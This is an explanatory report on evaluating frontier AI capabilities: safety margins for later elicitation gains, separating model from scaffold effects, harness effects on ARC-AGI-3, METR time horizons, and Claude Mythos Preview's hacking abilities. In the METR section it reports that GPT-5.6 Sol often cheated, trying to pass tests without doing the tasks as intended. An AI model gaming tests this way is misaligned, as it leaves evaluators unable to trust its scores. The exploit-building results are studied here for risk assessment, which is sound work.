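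This rule protects well against users who simply keep trying. If attempts are independent, someone with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The rule protects less well against a new scaffold, which might make a model succeed at tasks it had always failed.

Developers can also set a margin in points. It should cover how far the testers are already behind the attacker they have in mind, plus the gains they expect before the next test and before new safeguards are working:

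margin = present shortfall + monthly gain × (months between tests + months to add safeguards)

In a hypothetical case, a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50. The developer thinks its testers are 5 points behind a capable attacker and expects outsiders to gain 2 points a month.

| Months between tests | Months to add safeguards | Margin | Score at which to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 21 | 29 |
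| 3 | 2 | 15 | 35 |
| 3 | 0 | 11 | 39 |

The developer can use a smaller margin if it tests more often or prepares safeguards in advance. But gains don't arrive evenly, so the monthly figure doesn't reflect the risk of a sudden jump. A jump of 23 points, like the one Poetiq achieved, would take a model from 34 to 57. A developer that tests every three months and needs two months to add safeguards wouldn't have acted at 34, and the model would be well past the danger threshold when the news broke. If the developer thinks a jump of that size is plausible on the dangerous task, it needs a margin that covers the whole jump or safeguards it can switch on immediately.

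The formula isn't useful for open weights because the developer can't add safeguards to copies that other people already have. The developer has to allow for all the gains people might make while the model remains worth using. At 2 points a month for two years, that would be 48 points, which would leave almost no score low enough for release. Gains would probably slow before then, but a developer that relied on this and was wrong couldn't correct the mistake.

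The margin should also depend on how bad an error would be. Goemans and colleagues point out that the harm from missing an ability can grow even if testers miss abilities no more often than before. An undetected 10-point gain may matter little for a model that helps with simple scams but a great deal for one that is close to helping with a biological weapon.

### When to test again

Testing at fixed intervals is easy to plan and hard to forget, and it catches small improvements that wouldn't attract attention on their own. But it can be far too slow. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum comment, lists Gemini 3 Pro's own ARC scores, and Poetiq announced its improvement two days after the date in the title. A developer that waited six months for its next test would have missed the gain for nearly that long.

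A new method should therefore also trigger a test. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch the leaderboards for AI agents, along with research papers, code-sharing sites and social media. Developers would need a rule for which discoveries matter, since somebody posts a new scaffold almost every day. One possible rule is to re-test when a public system beats the developer's own result on a related, harmless benchmark by more than half the safety margin. With a 20-point margin, a public system that beat the developer's result by 12 points at finding ordinary software bugs would trigger new hacking tests.

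Public monitoring won't reveal methods that attackers keep to themselves. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers also share information about threats with other organisations and monitor how customers use their models. That helps with models a company hosts itself, but much less with models with open weights.

Lower prices can make a new test necessary even if nobody invents anything. According to the same forum comment, scoring 75% on ARC-AGI-1, the older and easier version of the benchmark, cost $200 per puzzle with o3-preview and about $0.49 with Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could pay for five attempts at the first price and about 2,000 at the second. Part of the drop came from using a different model, so it doesn't show how quickly one model gets cheaper, but a price cut on an existing model also lets an attacker buy more attempts.

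A developer that has already drawn a capability curve may not need to run this test. Suppose it estimated that a criminal group could spend $1,000 on a task, but measured the model's score at budgets up to $10,000. If the price then falls by 90%, $1,000 buys what $10,000 used to, so the old score at $10,000 shows what the model can do on the group's budget. If the developer stopped measuring at $1,000 while the score was still rising, it has to test again.

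The computing cost of re-testing can be modest. Land spent about $2,400 on a full run over the 120 public ARC puzzles. He found this too expensive to repeat many times, but a large AI company could easily afford it. Adapting a published puzzle solver to a dangerous task would cost more, because it takes specialists and a set of tasks that the solver's inventors haven't tuned it on.

### What developers and the EU require

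OpenAI's published policy treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, according to a passage quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The company plans to run cheap automated tests often and more thorough investigations less often. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company can now improve models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI also promises to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges, which could include a better scaffold built by outsiders.

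OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lists research categories for abilities that could lead to severe harm but don't yet meet the company's criteria for full tracking. OpenAI says it is developing better elicitation methods for these. That could help it find an ability early, but this research plan doesn't set a margin for gains after release.

OpenAI has acted before it was certain that a model had reached a threshold. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached its Critical level for hacking. OpenAI based this on several days of internal evaluations and on expert judgement. A "cannot rule out" standard works like a safety margin, because the developer acts on a plausible danger without waiting for a test to confirm it. The size of this margin depends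 on how much doubt the experts need before they say they cannot rule the danger out.

Anthropic's approach has changed more. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would need, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. A later version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, allowed release under ordinary safeguards if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This required a margin but left its size to judgement. If a model passed a threshold, Anthropic had to add safeguards and test again to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger ones.

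Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, Risk Reports and a procedure for external review. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. A reviewer could ask why the company expects outsiders to gain 5 points and not 20, which would never come up with a fixed pass mark. But a written argument is harder to check from outside than a rule like the 10% one from 2023.

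Goemans and colleagues at Google DeepMind want developers to estimate what an actor with given resources could draw out of a model over a given time, rather than the most the model could ever do. Such an estimate covers reachable capability at a future date, so it includes a margin for later gains. They say that DeepMind and Anthropic are investing in forecasts of these gains. But they list DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, alongside policies from OpenAI and Anthropic, among those that focus on finding and reducing risks before release.

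The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further by requiring monitoring after a model reaches the market. Riegler and colleagues note that EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and that the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict its availability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk assessments under EU law to models it has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally.

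These rules mainly concern the company that made the model. Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever builds the harness, controls it and can foresee its effects should have to assess it. They also argue that this party doesn't clearly fit any role in the EU's AI Act, such as provider, deployer, distributor or importer. If a company like Poetiq built a system for hacking, it would know about the gain before the model's developer did. Goemans and colleagues also want builders of unusually capable systems to run their own safety tests, though they admit it would be hard to find those builders among thousands of ordinary businesses.

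### Whether margins are only guesses

Critics can fairly say that nobody knows how large a safety margin should be. Eli and Joel, who studied post-training enhancements as part of risk-assessment work at SaferAI, tried to estimate how quickly the gains grow over time. They called their results very rough and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They wanted experiments that test how enhancements combine and that measure gains on benchmarks for dangerous abilities, instead of averaging over ordinary tasks. Goemans and colleagues also say that forecasts aren't yet reliable enough to base safety decisions on. They think systems gains are harder to extrapolate than inference gains, which are the most predictable because scores often follow a regular curve as compute rises.

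The available evidence supports very different margins. METR's experiment with GPT-4 would suggest a margin of less than 10 points for a well-trained agent, and the ARC systems more than 20. A company under commercial pressure could choose the smaller margin and cite METR's experiment to support it.

But a developer that uses no margin is also guessing that nobody will ever improve on its score. That guess is worse than most, because outsiders have often beaten developers' scores. Being unsure whether the right margin is 10 points or 20 doesn't justify setting it at zero.

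Developers could replace some of the guesswork with their own records. Suppose a company re-scored 20 of its older models a year after release, using the best methods then available, and 18 of them had gained 12 points or less. A 12-point margin would have been enough for 90% of them. The company could use its private tests of dangerous capabilities instead of relying on puzzles or on the results that outsiders choose to publish. The record would still come from weaker models, so it could miss a technique that works only on stronger ones.

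A wide margin may also lead a developer to restrict a harmless model or delay work that would help defenders. The developer can limit this by matching its response to the model's distance from the threshold. For example, it might monitor a model more closely and test it more often at 20 points below the threshold, and limit who can use it at 5 points below. The developer then doesn't have to base the entire release decision on a single uncertain number.

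Publishing the assumed gain would let others check whether the margin was large enough. If a company says it allowed for 15 points and an outside team later raises the same model's score on the same tasks by 20, the company's estimate was too low. The company should then review the margins on its other released models, because the same technique may work on them.

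## Separating a better model from a better test

When a company tests a new model with a new scaffold and compares the result with the old model's old score, the difference combines the effects of the new model and the new scaffold. Two extra tests can usually separate these effects.

### The two-by-two table

Testers usually start with the old model's score under the old method and the new model's score under the new one. They then re-score the old model with the new method and run the new model with the old method. All four tests should use the same tasks, marking rules and number of attempts. Here is an invented result:

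| | Old method | New method | Gain from the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| New model | 30% | 65% | 35 points |
| Gain from the model | 20 points | 40 points | |

Without the extra tests, the record would show a jump of 55 points, from 10% to 65%. The new model accounts for 20 of those points if we test both models with the old method, and for 40 if we test both with the new method. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the new method helps the new model more than it helps the old model.

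To get a single figure for each change, we can average its effect over the two possible orders. The new model adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second. The new method adds 15 points if it comes first and 35 if it comes second. The averages are 30 points for the model and 25 for the method.

Changing only the model would have raised the score by 20 points, and changing only the method would have raised it by 15. The other 20 points required both changes, but the average doesn't show this because it splits them equally between the two. It is better to publish all four scores, so that readers can pick the comparison they need.

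Someone extending the company's old series of scores needs the 20-point gain, because the earlier scores used the old method. If the new scaffold is already public, the 40-point gain is what an attacker gets by switching to the new model. The 15-point gain measures how much of the old model's ability the company had missed.

The joint part is also the hardest to measure, because it combines the errors in all four scores. If each score came from one attempt at each of 100 separate tasks, the margin of error on those 20 points would be about 17 points. Using the same tasks in every test and repeating the attempts would usually narrow that margin.

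### How the scale changes the answer

The size of the joint part also depends on the scale. Percentage points treat a rise from 1% to 3% as tiny, although the model now succeeds three times as often. Log-odds stretch out the two ends of the scale:

log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the success rate. The same four scores then look like this:

| | Old method | New method | Gain from the method |
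|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | −2.20 | −1.10 | 1.10 |
| New model | −0.85 | 0.62 | 1.47 |
| Gain from the model | 1.35 | 1.72 | |

In percentage points, the gain from the new model was twice as large with the new method as with the old one. In log-odds, it was only about 27% larger, and the joint part was 13% of the whole jump instead of 36%. If the new model had scored 56% instead of 65% with the new method, the new method would have tripled the odds of success for both models. The joint part would then have been zero in log-odds but still 11 percentage points. So whether newer models benefit more from scaffolding can depend on the scale used.

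The averaged split gives about 55% to the model on both scales here, but the two scales won't always agree. Percentage points are the natural choice if harm rises in proportion to the success rate. Log-odds are better for comparing growth among weak and strong models, although they are undefined at exactly 0% and 100%.

All-or-nothing scoring can create a joint effect out of nothing. Consider an attack with ten steps, all of which must succeed:

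| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Old model: success per step | 80% | 85% |
| Old model: completed attacks | 11% | 20% |
| New model: success per step | 90% | 95% |
| New model: completed attacks | 35% | 60% |

At each step, the new model adds 10 points with either method, and the new method adds 5 with either model. For completed attacks, the new model adds 24 points with the old method and 40 with the new one. This is another form of the artefact that Schaeffer and colleagues described in 2023. The extra points come from multiplying ten probabilities together, but anyone who saw only the completed attacks might conclude that the new method brought out a special ability in the new model.

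The jagged measure may still be the one that matters, as with the intruder who gets through 19 of 20 steps. METR similarly notes that raising reliability from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than raising it from 40% to 45%. The "number of nines" scale, −log₁₀(1 − *p*) for a success rate *p*, reflects this. On it, a rise from 40% to 45% adds about 0.04, and a rise from 95% to 99% adds 0.7. Testers can use success per step to explain a jump and completed attacks to judge how much harm it makes possible.

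### When the method is a token budget

The method in the table can also be a compute budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models at several token budgets on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The results for any two models at any two budgets fill a table.

METR quotes the conclusion of Folkerts and colleagues that newer models probably improved in two ways. Their scores rose faster at small budgets, which suggests the models used tokens more efficiently. The newer models also differed in whether they levelled off or kept progressing, which Folkerts and colleagues took as a sign of deeper specialist skill.

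The table can help tell these apart. Suppose a new model completes 7 steps of an attack with 10 million tokens, and the old one completes 4. If the old model also reaches 7 with 40 million tokens, and keeps matching the new model whenever it gets four times as many tokens, the new model is just four times as efficient. An attacker with the old model could make up the difference by paying for more tokens. If the old model stays at 5 steps no matter how many tokens it gets, the new model can do something the old one couldn't.

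AISI found that newer models gain more from extra compute, so the model's share of a jump will tend to look larger when both models get a large token budget than when both get a small one. Comparing a new model at 100 million tokens with an old one at 10 million doesn't show how much of the jump came from the better model and how much from the larger budget.

### One model, two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

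A widely repeated comparison of this kind, made after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, used scores from two different harnesses. The scores were for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, people compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, a jump of 92 points. TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same.

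ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the earlier part of long conversations (compaction). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

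The better harness raised Astra's score by 37 points. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) partly shows what Sol would have scored with the better harness. In July, OpenAI re-scored Sol with retained reasoning and compaction, but it used the public games, while Astra's scores come from ARC Prize's semi-private set.

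| | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | 7.8% | Missing |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

We can roughly estimate the missing score from the public games, where the two settings added 25 points to Sol's result, multiplying it by 2.9. Adding 25 points to 7.8% gives about 33%, while multiplying it by 2.9 gives about 22%. With the better harness, the gain from Sol to Astra would therefore be roughly 67 to 77 points. Averaging the two orders attributes 61 to 66 of the 92 points to the model and the rest to the harness.

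The popular comparison exaggerated how much the model contributed, but a large jump remains by any calculation. The estimate is crude, partly because OpenAI's harness may not have matched ARC Prize's adapter in every detail. The score also compares the model's play with a human baseline, so it isn't a simple success rate. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The effect of the harness also depended on OpenAI's reasoning setting, so there is no single "harness effect" to subtract. At the maximum level, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, a difference of 36 points. At the low level, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%, a difference of over 80 points.

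The same harness can suit some models better than others. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to figure out the game again every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so this setup handicapped them more than it would a model that relies on short written notes.

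In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet proposes excluding harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He would allow general settings that any customer can switch on, even if companies then use different ones, as long as they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses, which fills one row of the table for each new model.

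The method fails when both models reach the top of the scale. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, says it raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. TNW reports a similar result with a harness from Nvidia. If those results hold up, Astra's 33-point lead over Opus 5 on the Standard harness disappears with a strong one. But a tie at nearly 100% doesn't mean the models are equally able, because the games are then too easy to separate them. Strands is also promoting its own product, so an independent run on semi-private games would be more convincing.

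### Cheating and the marking rule

Sometimes the jump comes from how testers mark the answers, while the model's behaviour and tools stay the same. METR (2026) found this when it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate. Sol often cheated, meaning it tried to pass the tests without doing the tasks as METR intended.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
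|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Going from the first rule to the last multiplies the horizon by at least 24, or about 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the choice of scoring rule adds a year and a half of apparent progress. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement and relied instead on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared. The Decoder reports that METR considered Sol not far above the best existing models.

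Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that gave METR the most information about a strong model, and the interval became so wide that the estimate was almost useless. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR's standard rule therefore gives something closer to a lower bound.

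If testers changed the rule for scoring cheating between two models, they could apply the new rule to the old model's saved transcripts without running anything again. Rescoring matters most when the models cheat at different rates. The Decoder describes Sol as cheating on software tests more than any model before it, so a lenient rule would raise its score more than an older model's and make the gap between them look larger. Cheating can reasonably count as evidence of danger, since finding a loophole takes skill, but that is a different ability and belongs in a separate score.

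### New tasks and corrected statistics

Sol's estimate was so sensitive partly because METR had few very long tasks. According to The Decoder, only 5 of its 228 tasks were for 16 hours or more. METR (2026) explains that each model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. It then fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In simplified form, the curve is

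chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon and β controls how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

Suppose β is 1 and the fit used only five 16-hour tasks. A model that solved two of them would have a horizon of about 11 hours, and one that solved three would have a horizon of 24 hours. The real fit uses every task, so one success moves the horizon less, but the estimate is still sensitive to single tasks near the top of the range. *How to game the METR plot* argues that, given this type of curve, a new model that solves one additional task is almost guaranteed to stay on the existing exponential trend.

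METR tried to improve its coverage in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR also changed or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored, and moved its tests to different software. Anyone who compared a new model's score on the revised suite with an old model's score on the original could have mistaken the effect of these changes for progress in the models.

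METR guarded against this by re-estimating the horizons of 14 models on the new suite. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the old and new series under separate labels, so readers can compare models within one version. But METR changed both the tasks and the software, so the new estimates don't show how much each contributed to the change in a model's horizon. Running a few models on the old tasks with the new software would separate the two effects.

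Changes to the statistics can have the opposite effect. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its statistical model that had inflated recent horizons. The fix cut some of them by up to 20%. If an old AI model's uncorrected horizon was 10 hours and a new one's was 15, correcting only the new one, to 12 hours, would make a 50% gain look like 20%. Analysts can avoid this by recalculating every AI model's horizon from the raw results, which METR publishes.

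Evaluators will have to keep replacing the tasks. METR (2026) described even the 1.1 suite as nearly saturated by February, meaning the strongest models were passing almost everything in it. Evaluators also need to run some older models on each new suite. Otherwise, they can't compare results across suites when people most want to know whether progress has sped up.

### Results that arrive late

Dating results by when they were published can create a false jump, just as dating them by when the test was run can. Suppose a paper published in January 2026 reports a score of 20% for a model released in January 2024. A month later, another paper reports 60% for a model released in December 2025. The score seems to triple in a month if the results are dated by publication, even though the models were released almost two years apart.

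*Frontier Lag* suggests that such delays are common. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models. They ranked the models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Among the 12,668 papers they could place on the index, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time of the tests. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

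The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Only 18.4% of the papers examined in full text gave test dates, so the authors had to estimate many of them. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. These papers may have been more careful in general, so the true figure for the whole literature could lie between 3.52 points and the larger overall estimate.

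The paper distinguishes three sources of delay and confusion: testing an old model, testing the cheaper version when a stronger one from the same family is available, and not reporting the settings. Only about a fifth of the full-text articles on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. When two such articles report different results, the cause may be a newer model, a more expensive one, or a changed setting on the same kind of model.

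*Frontier Lag* also shows how hard it is to separate these causes using published results. It multiplies the losses from several weaker choices to get an illustrative 12% of frontier performance. But four of the steps also change the model. The scaffold step, for example, goes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the drop isn't due to the scaffold alone. The paper acknowledges this. Filling in the two-by-two table would require runs that nobody had done.

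Missing models also distort the dates. METR warns that it may measure a model long after its release, or skip it. If a series has scores for the first and third models but not the second, two ordinary steps look like one large step. Before calling a jump between two points sudden, readers should check how many releases fall between them.

Companies sometimes also revise old scores. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five figures had changed. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench had gone from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. If a new model scored 40%, its gain would be 34.5 points against the first figure and 28.5 against the second. A chart should therefore record the model's release date, the test date, the settings, and which version of the published score it uses.

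### When one of the four tests is impossible

When a company retires an old model, outsiders can no longer re-score it, but the developer still can if it has kept the weights. The developer should also keep the transcripts so that testers can later apply a new marking rule or a lower token limit. Transcripts can't show what the old model would have done with tools it never had.

If a model has been retired, testers can estimate its score with a new scaffold by using the most similar model still available. Suppose the retired model scored 10% with the old scaffold, and a similar one rises from 12% to 30% with the new one. Adding the same 18 points gives an estimate of 28% for the retired model, while multiplying its odds by the same factor gives 26%. Repeating this with two or three substitutes gives some idea of the error. If the results differ widely, the estimate is too weak to use.

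Without any substitute, the missing score could fall within a wide range. In the invented table, if we assume only that the new method doesn't hurt the old model and that the new model is at least as good as the old one, the old model's score with the new method could be anything from 10% to 65%. The new model could therefore be responsible for all of the 55-point increase, none of it, or anything in between. Testers could still report the 20-point gain with the old method.

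The other test is missing when the old scaffold can't run the new model, perhaps because the company has changed the format for using tools. Engineers can write a small program that translates between the old format and the new one. They should try it on an old model first. If that model still scores about 10%, the translation probably hasn't changed the test, and they can use it on the new model. If the score moves to 18%, they have made a third method and should label it that way.

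When translation fails, the common method can be a simple scaffold that runs both models. Testers should read the transcripts from both, because a scaffold may run without errors and still discard something the new model depends on, as the official ARC-AGI-3 harness did with Sol's reasoning. A low score from such a setup fairly reflects how the model performs under those conditions, but it would make the model's share of the jump look too small.

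If neither extra test is possible, nobody can tell how much of the jump came from the better model and how much from the better test, and an honest evaluator will say so. Evaluators can prevent this by running at least one current model with both the old and new methods every time the method changes, before anyone retires the model or deletes the old scaffold. The two extra tests would cost only about $7,200 at the price given earlier for AISI's main hacking suite, about $3,600 for five runs of every task.

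## Claude Mythos Preview and the apparent cyber jump of 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not release to the public because of its skill at hacking. It gave selected companies and open-source projects access through Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in usage credits, so they could fix flaws in important software before similar models became common. Critics replied that older models could find many of the same flaws, and that the apparent leap owed a lot to marketing and a large budget.

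An attacker has to find a vulnerability, a weakness in a program, and then build an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. People on both sides often wrote as if these were one ability, but they can improve at different rates. For Mythos Preview, the evidence of a jump is much better for building exploits than for finding vulnerabilities.

### What Anthropic claimed

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) presented Anthropic's evidence on the day of the announcement in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. They reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They said they had thousands more that looked serious, but maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the model's findings, so outsiders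 couldn't check most of the claim. Experts paid by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of them.

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic had asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it got 181 working exploits. A month before the announcement, the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them.

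Another of Anthropic's tests covers both abilities. Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash in each run from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100 and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and took complete control of ten programs.

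Mythos Preview therefore caused between two and four times as many crashes as Opus 4.6, depending on whether the tier 1 figure for Opus 4.6 already includes its tier 2 crashes. Cases of complete control rose from zero to ten. A crash is only a rough sign that a model has found a vulnerability, and one run each doesn't guarantee equal compute, but the results suggest that the ability to exploit vulnerabilities improved more than the ability to find them.

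Carlini and colleagues say they found the new vulnerabilities with the same simple scaffold they used in their earlier searches. The model first rates how likely each file in a project is to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies then work through the most promising files, running the program to test suspected bugs, and a final copy checks the reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the old flaw. The scaffold hadn't changed, so it remains unclear how much of the result came from a better model and how much from more searching.

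### Breaks in the trend

AISI's main hacking tests give independent evidence that the models themselves had changed. The scaffold and token limit stayed the same, so a better scaffold or more tokens can't explain a jump in the results. If anything, the fixed limit would hold newer models back. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend implied.

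The February trend didn't depend on any single model, since leaving out any one of them moved the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. But it is hard to say how far above the trend the two new models were, because they had almost reached the top of the test. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with the token limit, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six. AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. A breakthrough at Anthropic alone can't be the whole explanation, because models from two companies exceeded the old trend within three months.

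Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated the size of the jump by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The trend would have reached its score in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

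Most of the benchmarks in the index test exploit building, so it is a poor measure of how well models find vulnerabilities. It also combines results from many testers. Some count a single attempt at each task, while one of OpenAI's benchmarks counts success within 12 attempts. Epoch AI tried to keep the scores within each benchmark comparable, but it couldn't confirm the testing conditions for every score. Part of the 7 months could therefore come from differences in elicitation, so tests that ran old and new models under the same conditions are better evidence than the index.

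### One name for two checkpoints

The name Mythos Preview covered both an early checkpoint and a stronger version that Anthropic gave Glasswing participants. Some people concluded from benchmarks in the spring that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, but many of them were comparing GPT-5.5 with the early checkpoint.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported on the early checkpoint in April. The tests included two cyber ranges that simulated a corporate network and an industrial network, and each attempt at a range could use up to 100 million tokens. On the corporate network, the early checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI later tested the newer checkpoint and GPT-5.5.

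| | Mythos Preview, early | Mythos Preview, later | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate network taken over | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Industrial network taken over | Never | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |

The later checkpoint solved the corporate network twice as often and was the first model to solve the industrial one, though the two checkpoints tie in the first and last columns. With only ten attempts, chance could produce a gap at least as wide as 6 against 3 between two equally good models about a quarter of the time. Neither network had active defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so the results don't show what the models could do against a well-protected company.

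Easy tests also hid the difference. Epoch AI found that many of the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated. In a hypothetical case, one model might score 97% on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, while a better model scores 99% and 60%. The two would look tied on a test made only of easy tasks.

The highest possible score may also be below 100%. In CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known flaws, Epoch AI judged that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to work from, so it treated 95% as a perfect score. It suspected that the real maximum was even lower.

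### Building exploits

Two harder benchmarks appeared within weeks of the announcement. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported how Anthropic's models did on both. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Every model works in the same harness for up to 300 turns. Models get three tries at each flaw in each of two versions of the test, one of which adds reminders to use the whole budget.

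Mythos Preview achieved the most serious result, running its own code in the engine, on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so in the same harness. One other entry on the public leaderboard, which used a private scaffold, did so twice. The two successes added by the private scaffold are a useful measure of how much elicitation might explain, and they still left a gap of 19 to Mythos Preview.

ExploitGym is larger, with 898 known flaws in several kinds of software. Models have two hours for each, with the usual security protections turned off. Mythos Preview built a working exploit for 157 of the flaws, and Opus 4.6 for 15. The figures are 226 and 36 if attempts that succeeded through a different flaw also count. Each model ran in its developer's own harness, so both used Claude Code. Because the limit is on time rather than tokens, a faster model can do more, but speed seems unlikely to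 account for a tenfold difference.

Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, which is a reason for some caution. But the ExploitBench team received the transcripts and verified the results, and a program does the scoring, without human or AI judges. AISI's results are also consistent with Anthropic's.

The jump in exploit building looks real, because it remains when the old and new models are tested on the same flaws with the same harness and limits. A better scaffold might narrow the gap, but Opus 4.6 would have to produce ten times as many exploits on ExploitGym to close it.

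Counts of finished exploits still make the change look more sudden than it was. An exploit usually needs several steps to work, and ExploitBench scores 16 of them separately. Every model could trigger the flaws. From Opus 4.6 onwards, models could also take some of the next steps inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area that limits the damage a flaw can do. Only Mythos Preview could reliably get out of the sandbox, which it did for more than half the flaws. Anthropic therefore had a model with a milder form of the ability before Mythos Preview, but someone who looked only at finished exploits would hardly have noticed it.

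A model that can build an exploit may also misjudge whether it matters. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, found Mythos Preview "extremely powerful for source code audits" but less so at validating exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). XBOW thought the model sometimes overstated the practical significance of its findings. Companies that tried such models generally got the best results when experienced researchers checked the findings.

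### Whether older models could find the same flaws

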